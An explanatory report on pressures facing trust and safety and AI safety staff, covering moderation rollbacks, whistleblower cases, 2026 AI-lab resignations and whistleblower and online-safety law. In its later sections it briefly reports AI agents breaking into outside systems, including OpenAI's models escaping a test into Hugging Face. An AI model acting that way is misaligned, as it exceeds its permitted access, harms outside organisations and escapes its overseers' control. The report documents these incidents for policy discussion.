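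Meta said it had been removing too many posts. In December 2024 it was removing millions a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, meaning that the posts hadn't broken its rules.

A separate complaint is that the rules themselves were wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the Covid-19 virus. It stopped in May, when the origin of the virus had come under open scientific and political dispute. A moderator who deleted such a post in March was applying the rule correctly. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove some Covid posts, including humour and satire, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. People who think earlier moderation went too far can point to these examples, but Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, finds little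 evidence for the broader claim of bias against conservatives.

After the change, Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called these increases small. In relative terms, they are about 15% and 40%. Meta attributed part of the rise in violent and graphic content to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

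These figures make the new policy look better than it is. If Meta halved its removals, it would halve its mistakes without getting any better at judging posts. And prevalence covers only what breaks the current rules, so an insult that Meta used to forbid and now allows is no longer counted, even though users can still see it. Waiting for complaints probably also means that Meta misses many bad experiences, since Béjar's figures for Instagram suggest that very few people report them.

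It is harder to say whether Meta acted out of conviction or to please the new president. According to Platformer, Meta hoped to win Trump's favour and succeeded. The timing fits that explanation, but Zuckerberg had voiced some of the same regrets before he could know who would win the election. Both motives could have led to the same decision.

Companies also learned that they could cut back on this work without obvious financial harm. Some trust and safety staff argue that their work pays for itself because advertisers don't want to appear beside racist posts. Jackson replies that Meta's share price reached a record after it loosened its rules, and that advertisers seemed to be returning to X. Meta's share price depends on much besides its hate speech policy, so this is weak evidence that moderation has no commercial value, but it is still awkward for staff who have told their executives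 that cutting moderation would be ruinous.

### The retreat from diversity programmes

In January 2025 Meta ended its main diversity programmes, citing a changing legal and policy landscape. Google dropped its targets for hiring from underrepresented groups the following month. By then, Trump had ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes, which gave companies with government business a reason to be cautious.

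Product inclusion work, such as testing a camera on dark skin, is separate from diversity hiring and gives nobody preference for a job. But a team that shares a department, a budget or even the word "inclusion" with a diversity programme can suffer when that programme closes. The number of jobs lost is hard to estimate because companies rarely report product inclusion staff separately, and some of those staff now do similar work under another title. Meta's chief diversity officer moved to a role focused on accessibility and engagement, which suggests that making products work for disabled people was easier to defend than other parts of the job.

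Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist whose skin tone scale Google uses to test its products, told the Associated Press in 2025 that Google would still want its products to work for customers in India, China and Africa. He thought this part of the work was fairly safe from politics. He was less sure about funding for future projects, given the political mood and the rush to bring AI to market.

The work has also produced failures that its opponents can cite. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. The company stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem. In July 2025 Trump signed an order requiring language models that the government uses to be neutral and unbiased. A fairness team could reasonably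 say that it tests for neutrality, but an executive may prefer not to argue this with a customer as large as the US government.

### Visas for people who worked in moderation

The US government has also acted against individuals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would refuse visas to foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". Most of his department's examples were of officials using state power, for instance to threaten arrests or fine American platforms.

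The policy then widened, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026). In December 2025, a State Department cable told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work in fact-checking, "content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety", and to seek grounds for refusal if they found it. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) points out that this would include a European who had worked to keep child abuse images off the internet.

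Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was a former European commissioner, and the others led groups that study disinformation or help victims of online abuse. Rubio called them "leading figures of the global censorship-industrial complex", Nate Raymond reported for Reuters. One of the five, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was already a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable.

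The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued over the policy in March 2026. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended it while the case continues. The government argued that the policy targeted people who help foreign governments censor Americans, not people who merely favour moderation. Boasberg accepted that stopping foreign officials from suppressing Americans' speech was a legitimate aim, but the government couldn't connect the private researchers and campaigners it had punished with any use of foreign state power. He concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened people who want more moderation but not those who want less.

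The order suspends the policy for everyone it could affect, including trust and safety staff with no ties to the coalition. The government had asked Boasberg to protect only the coalition's members. He did not rule on individual cases, so the order doesn't give a visa to anyone who had already been refused one, and officials can still act on grounds unrelated to protected speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case page from the coalition's lawyers, shows the suspension still in force and lists no appeal. Boasberg has since partly granted the coalition's request to clarify the order and asked both sides for further arguments.

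The visa policy came after the cuts of 2022 to 2024, so it can't explain them. It is more likely to affect who does the remaining work. A company that needs a moderation specialist who speaks Burmese or Amharic may have to recruit abroad, and applicants who have read about the cable may prefer jobs with a different title. Some of the coalition's foreign members had already narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country.

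### Is the field declining or changing?

For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed 20 people who work in the field. They concluded that layoffs, restructuring, political attacks and changing priorities among executives had weakened the profession, perhaps enough to threaten its existence. One interviewee thought companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another said that a chief executive's job is to maximise value for shareholders, so he would do the right thing only when it also maximised that value.

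Twenty people interviewed during a wave of layoffs are likely to be gloomier than the field as a whole over a longer period. At the 2025 TrustCon conference, workers told Platformer that their jobs were mostly the same despite policy changes. They were still checking users' ages, building software to detect adults who groom children, and dealing with apps that make fake nude images. They said new laws had finally forced their companies to take child safety seriously. Colleagues from abroad were less shocked by the political pressure because they had worked for years under governments that demand content removals. But workers also described colleagues who had quit, stopped making an effort or taken medical leave for burnout, and many feared losing their jobs if they spoke publicly.

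Citron and Waldman think that companies are keeping the work that helps them comply with the law and losing the broader effort to make their services healthy places to be, so the field only appears to be collapsing. The steps a compliance specialist takes to satisfy a rule may not be the ones a safety specialist would take to make users safer. A company can therefore produce an excellent risk report without making its product any less dangerous.

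Jackson, who reviewed an earlier version of the argument, thinks it gives too little weight to politics, since Meta's looser hate speech rules didn't come from an excess of paperwork. He also finds it odd to credit self-regulation with better results when companies made many of their past improvements because they feared a law or a scandal. His objection is fair for the United States. Platformer combines the two explanations, arguing that European law led companies to focus on compliance in Europe and that they relaxed in the United States, where the law required less.

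In more hopeful accounts, the work is becoming more skilled. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) predicts that automation will reduce routine moderation and make complex, serious cases more important. PwC is a consultancy and benefits commercially from complexity, but the prediction fits what companies have done so far. The change would do little to help contractors, in Manila for example, whose jobs consisted of routine cases.

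Microsoft and OpenAI argue instead that responsibility belongs in the teams that build the products. This has some merit because specialists inside a product team are more likely to see a plan while it is still easy to change. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a company can dissolve several safety teams and still stop its most valuable work over a risk. But Frimpong warns that accountability can become unclear when engineers, lawyers, policy staff and executives all share oversight. Spreading the work is a plausible improvement if each product team has a named person with time for the job and someone outside the team to appeal to. If the company only announces that safety is everyone's responsibility, engineers will probably keep working towards their existing targets.

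Citron and Waldman want trust and safety staff to have a union that could help them negotiate job security, so that they risk less when they object to a launch. Jackson likes the idea but thinks it would be hard to achieve under the Trump administration, which has greatly weakened the federal labour board.

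## What can staff do when internal reporting fails?

Suppose a reviewer at a photo app reports that its portrait filter lightens dark skin, and the company decides to launch the filter anyway. She can accept the decision or take her concern to someone who had no part in it. Telling more people usually puts more pressure on the company, but it also increases the risk to her job and savings.

### From a memo to a resignation

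| Option | Who learns of the concern | Protection in the United States | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting memo | Colleagues and managers | Little, unless it reports something illegal | A dated record, and sometimes a change of mind |
| Internal hotline | Compliance staff or lawyers | Company policy, and the law in some cases | An inquiry by people outside the product team |
| The board | Directors, and probably the chief executive | Much the same as for a hotline | An order that executives can't overrule |
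| A regulator | Officials, usually in confidence | The strongest, if a whistleblower law covers the harm | Demands for documents, fines or a court case |
| The press | Potentially everyone | Very little for private-sector staff | Pressure from the public, advertisers and politicians |
| Public resignation | Potentially everyone | No job left to protect, but secrecy terms still apply | Attention, and more freedom to criticise |

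The order is approximate. Someone who resigns quietly risks less than someone who signs an angry memo. An anonymous hotline may not hide who made a report. If only six people saw the results of the skin tone test, their manager can make a good guess at who reported them.

Most US employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a memo raising concerns does little to protect its writer. But it is evidence of what the company knew and when. Lawyers may obtain it years later, as happened with Instagram's survey of bad experiences, and an executive who realises this may take the memo more seriously.

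Directors can remove a chief executive, but the removal may not last. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of dishonesty. The board dismissed Altman that November. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru, who had helped invent datasheets, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They warned that training the models used a lot of energy, that the training data were too large to check for prejudice, and that readers could mistake fluent text for understanding.

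Google's internal reviewers cleared the paper for submission to a conference. In November managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, later wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

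Gebru asked who had objected to the paper and how they had reached their decision. If Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she wrote, she would arrange a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On 2 December a manager replied that Google couldn't meet her conditions and accepted her resignation. The manager ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the group.

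Google says Gebru resigned, but she says Google fired her. She had threatened to leave on a date to be agreed, and Google ended her employment before then for a reason of its own, so "resigned" doesn't describe well how the job ended. The word also matters legally, because someone who resigns usually has a weaker claim for wrongful dismissal.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the episode's effect on staff but did not say that the company had been wrong to end Gebru's employment. Google later changed how it handles some departures. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her own emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. The conference published the paper in March, and the dispute probably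 brought it far more readers.

### Sophie Zhang's memo

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook as a data scientist in 2018 to find fake engagement, such as likes from accounts that don't belong to real people. She began to look for politicians who benefited from it. She found that an administrator of then Honduran president Juan Orlando Hernández's Facebook page also ran hundreds of other pages made to look like ordinary people. According to the Guardian, nearly four in five of the users who liked Hernández's posts during six weeks in 2018 were fake.

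Zhang reported the Honduran operation in August 2018, and Facebook took almost a year to remove it. She also reported a network of pages in Azerbaijan that the ruling party used to harass its opponents. Guy Rosen, the vice-president in charge of this work, told her that the company should start with the most important countries and problems and work down, because it had so many kinds of abuse to deal with.

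Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020, citing her performance. She turned down $64,000 in severance pay because the agreement would have stopped her from criticising the company. On her last day, she posted a memo of about 6,600 words for her colleagues, describing political manipulation in many countries and her distress at having to decide, with little help, which cases to pursue. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and published extracts.

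Rosen replied publicly that Zhang was describing fake likes, which Facebook routinely removed and which were less urgent than other threats. His team did have to choose among threats, and Zhang couldn't see all its work. But a president who invents supporters to deceive his own citizens is more serious than a shop that buys likes, and a ranking that starts with the most important countries will tend to put Honduras near the bottom.

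In October 2020, weeks after BuzzFeed's story, Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network, which Zhang had reported 14 months earlier. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity helped. In 2021 she gave internal documents to the Guardian and testified to the British Parliament.

### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Frances Haugen prepared much more carefully. Her main concern was that Facebook knew from its own research about harm to users but gave the public a more reassuring account. In December 2020 the company broke up the civic integrity team she worked on. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of documents. She gave them to Congress and to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its stories in September. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which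 regulates US financial markets.

Haugen's complaints to the SEC compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research, because the SEC can act against a company that misleads investors but has no power over whether an app makes teenagers unhappy. This argument gave her access to one of the better US whistleblower schemes. The SEC can keep an informant's identity confidential, the law forbids employers to retaliate, and an informant can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million.

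According to one slide that Haugen disclosed, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Those corrections were fair, and the research also relied on what teenagers believed had caused their feelings, which is weak evidence of the actual cause. The slide was better evidence that Facebook's researchers had told their managers about a possible harm.

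Facebook also attacked Haugen's authority to speak. It said she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. These objections would have mattered more if she had asked people to rely on her word, but she had documents that let others check what she said, so the company had to argue about its own research.

In late September 2021, after the first stories, Facebook suspended its plan for a version of Instagram for children. Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Lawsuits have since drawn on her documents, and other Meta employees have also gone to Congress with concerns about children's safety in virtual reality. Haugen had unusual financial resources, and told the New York Times that she had enough money because she had bought cryptocurrency at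 the right time.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares, hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. But Vox published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

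A threat like this can work even if no one carries it out. A former employee who worries that one critical interview could cost her $2 million will probably turn it down, and outsiders won't know she had anything to say.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

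That last request would let an employee act when everyone inside has dismissed a real danger. She would also have to judge whether the other routes had failed, and publishing details of a model's weakness could help people exploit it. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily, and said public disclosure should be a last resort while no adequate anonymous process existed.

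### What the companies now promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later in 2024. Staff can use an anonymous hotline and remain free to report to government agencies, and the company promises not to retaliate. Anthropic made related commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, and complaints about that executive can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. It had included such terms in some earlier severance agreements, and in July 2024 it told the people who had signed them that they could speak.

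These policies partly meet the letter's first two requests. A promise not to punish criticism protects an employee who says "the company is moving too fast", but that employee may need to reveal a confidential test result to show why. Neither company has given its staff general permission to disclose such information publicly. Each company is also the first to judge whether it has broken its own promise not to retaliate.

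Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. If they suspect retaliation, some will keep quiet even if company policy forbids it.

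### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, rather than safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they must build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful. He was leaving the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

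Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic backed much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled outlier, although it is evidence of what insiders believe and doesn't measure the risk.

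*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside the company. Altman made the same commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But executives already had reasons to act when Coxon's post appeared. AI companies were disclosing that their agents had broken into outside systems, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. In the same month as Coxon's post, Republican senators blocked attempts to hurry two AI safety bills through Congress.

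David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he said he had quit after three and a half years because the company's culture was broken. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear power stations.

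Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Trial and error is a sensible way to fix a portrait filter, because the company can correct it next month and apologise, but it is a much worse way to find out that an agent will attack another company's computers.

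OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That doesn't address Robinson's complaint, since a company can add safeguards after every failure and still move too fast to prevent the next one. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report, published days before Robinson's essay, that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model tests to keep releases on schedule. They also cite OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of safety concerns, which is better evidence for the company than its reply.

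### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He began by saying that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he loved his work. He suspects that people at the companies are now reasoning the same way.

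Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. Each company says it must win because its rivals would be less careful, and some add that the United States must beat China. He rejects both arguments because he thinks nobody is ready to build such systems safely, whoever gets there first. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He therefore wants researchers to join organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

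Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it. He also concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Some people stay at AI companies, or join them, because they think they can do more from inside. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some kinds of impact are possible only inside a leading AI company. He thinks Anthropic can compete with the leading companies while still giving priority to safety, although he also believes humanity is handling AI about as badly as it could. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help decide what character and values its model Claude should have, and he can now help write the document that describes them rather than criticise it from outside.

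Carlsmith's account, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, also illustrates a drawback of joining. A reader asked why he would accept shares, since he might have to judge further training unsafe and would lose money if the company listened. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but accepted that the incentive might still distort his judgement. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, many employees had a similar conflict of interest.

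Whether someone should resign depends largely on who would replace them and how many of their colleagues are cautious. If five of the nine people who vote on model launches are usually cautious, replacing one of them with someone bolder would change every close vote. If only two are cautious, a resignation would not change any outcomes, but by resigning publicly the person might at least inform outsiders how the votes were going.

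Staff who stay may also lower their standards gradually. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had come to see the race as inevitable and just tried to do their own part as safely as possible. As a precaution, an employee can write down when she joins what would make her leave, such as a launch that goes ahead after a failed safety test, and show the list to a friend outside the company.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI companies' systems, as he explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is improving. He wants AI companies to report incidents and near misses and to submit to outside assessment. METR can publish conclusions that an employee couldn't, but it depends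 partly on the companies for access.

### Why the law misses legal harms

US whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of crimes, such as fraud or the dumping of toxic waste, but AI staff often worry about something that no law forbids. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, no single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. The federal law that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public applies only to government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

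It is unclear whether the law would have protected someone who warned a government agency, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, that the models might escape from their test, because she would have been reporting a danger rather than an offence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives staff partial protection. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act about a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

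The danger has to be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee's fear that a model would help kill 20 people would not meet that threshold. Neither would the photo app reviewer's concern, no matter how many people the filter insulted. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, and older California law protects reports of other illegal conduct.

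SB 53 also covers few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson would probably have qualified, but Coxon, who researched training methods, might not have. SB 53 wouldn't have protected either of them for what he did, because it doesn't cover essays in The Atlantic or posts on X.

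European Union law covers more kinds of worker, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Under a 2019 directive, employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, but staff can go directly to the authorities. The directive also protects someone who goes public if the authorities haven't acted in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, it must prove it had another reason.

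The directive applies to breaches of EU law, so it appears to have the same gap as American law. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. Since August 2026, the directive's protections have covered reports of such breaches. These protections will probably be most useful to people who work in Europe, and most staff at the leading laboratories work elsewhere.

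### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the US Senate would fill much of the gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced *S. 1792* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. They could report to their employer, Congress or a federal agency, and companies couldn't force them to arbitrate disputes privately. A worker who faced retaliation could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill.

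The bill has been with a Senate committee since May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against retaliation. As of late August, Congress had enacted none of these.

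Supporters of the bill still want changes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill could leave out specialists a company hires to test its models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. AIWI (2026), the campaign group that published their analysis, also wants to protect people who go public when other reporting has failed or a danger is serious and imminent. Protecting them would bring US law closer to the European rule.

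Companies can reasonably object to a broad law because an employee may be mistaken, or may report a minor risk to make a deserved dismissal look like retaliation. The bill partly addresses this by requiring that employees reasonably believe what they report. A mistaken report to an agency also does less damage than a mistaken publication, because officials can investigate it without revealing a company's secrets to its competitors.

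Even a good law can leave whistleblowers worse off. Suppose a dismissed engineer loses $500,000 in pay and would receive $1 million if she won a retaliation case. She would need a 50% chance of winning to break even on average, before counting legal fees, years of waiting or shares she might have earned. Retaliation is hard to prove when the employer can point to a poor review or a reorganisation, so who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as the size of the award.

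### Secrets and visas

Most technology workers sign confidentiality agreements. Under US law, a company generally can't use one to stop an employee from reporting a crime to the authorities. But few employees know exactly what these agreements can forbid, and the Senate bill's sponsors say the agreements have a "chilling effect" on people who want to alert the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

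Trade secret law has the same gap as whistleblower law. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends an agency the details of a dangerous but legal training method may not be covered, and one who sends them to a journalist almost certainly isn't. An engineer considering either should talk to a lawyer before copying anything.

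Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing the information with an outside AI safety organisation. The accusation alone doesn't show whether they were trying to warn anyone. Companies need to be able to protect their secrets, some of which would be dangerous if misused. But staff who want a second opinion on a risk will often think first of an outside safety group, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to one.

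Foreign employees have more to lose. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she has children at school and an unfinished application for permanent residence, she may decide that even writing an internal memo is too risky. An award of double back pay years later wouldn't restore her right to stay in the country.

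## How have laws and lawsuits changed the work?

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after a company has rejected their concerns. Newer online safety laws apply earlier, because they require large platforms to look for risks, write them down and report them to directors. In lawsuits, lawyers for injured users can obtain old memos and chat messages and read them to a jury. This gives executives a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to prefer that employees not put them in writing.

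### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) became law in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. The risks include illegal content, harm to children or to anyone's mental health, and damage to elections or to rights such as privacy and free expression. They must consider how their algorithms, moderation and advertising affect each risk, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

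It must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. If the photo app were big enough, this rule would probably cover an AI tool that can edit people's clothing. A reviewer who first heard of the tool two weeks before its launch could ask to see the assessment, and a product manager who didn't have one would have a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

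Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Its examples include redesigning a feature, adding moderation staff, improving internal testing and checking users' ages. The company chooses which of them to use.

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company pays for an independent audit every year. It must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and they can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. If their opinion is anything less than "positive", they recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt a plan for making them or explain in writing why it won't. Most of the algorithm auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had seen organisations leave recommendations unimplemented, which the DSA still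 allows if the company gives its reasons. The company must later publish the audit report and the results of its risk assessment, but it can remove confidential information first.

Article 41 does the most for people inside the company. It requires a compliance team that is independent of the company's operations and has enough authority and resources to do its job. The team's head reports directly to the company's management body, usually its board, and the company can't remove that person without the board's approval. The board must review the company's approach to these risks at least once a year and make sure there are adequate resources to manage them. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had none of this and had to ask product managers for engineers' time.

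However, the protection against removal covers the head of compliance, not the reviewer who found the problem. The head can warn the board but can't veto a launch. The company that legally provides the service in Europe is often an Irish subsidiary, whose directors may not be the people who approve launches in California.

### The British version

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers many more companies, including small ones. Every site and app in scope had until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk that illegal content posed to its users, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*. Under codes from the regulator, Ofcom, each provider should name a senior person who answers to its highest governing body for these duties. Ofcom said it was not satisfied that governance in the technology sector was "universally good enough", and that it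 expected such measures to focus senior executives' decisions on safety.

| | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | An independent audit every year | Ofcom can audit a company, inspect its premises and interview staff |
| Responsible person | An independent head of compliance, who reports to the board | A named senior person, who answers to the top governing body |
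| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Criminal liability for managers | None in the Act | In some cases |

Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* describes Ofcom's power to interview staff. This could matter a great deal to someone who would never contact a regulator unprompted, because answering an official's question is less frightening than volunteering a complaint. Computer Weekly reports that managers can face criminal liability for failing to comply with Ofcom's requests for information, or for not ensuring that the company meets its child safety duties. But the senior person whom a British provider names might also have revenue targets, whereas the DSA requires compliance staff to be independent of operations.

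Ofcom began to check compliance before the first deadline passed. On 3 March 2025 it announced an enforcement programme and ordered certain providers to submit their assessments by the end of the month, as the law firm Bristows (2025) explains. The orders went to large platforms and to smaller sites that might pose particular risks, and any provider that ignored them could face enforcement action. Staff whose managers kept postponing an assessment could now cite a deadline. But it is much easier for Ofcom to check that an assessment has arrived than to judge whether its writers looked hard for problems.

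Ofcom told providers in its October 2026 bulletin to prepare to use hash matching against intimate images shared without consent, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Some services will also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments.

### Does regulation turn safety into paperwork?

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who studies platform regulation at Stanford, is the best-known critic of this approach. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), she argues that companies are starting to handle decisions about speech the way they handle compliance with tax or bribery rules, as something to standardise, count and show to an inspector. A platform that removes too many posts to stay out of trouble silences people who broke no law, whereas a bank that reports too many suspicious payments wastes some money.

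The DSA's public database illustrates her worry. Each time a platform such as YouTube removes a comment, it has to file a report with more than a dozen pieces of information. By October 2024 the database held over nine billion reports. Anyone can look up how often the chat service Discord removed something as a "risk for public security", but not what the posts said. Staff have to fit their reasons into the regulators' categories, which at the time included gender-based violence but not violence over sexual orientation.

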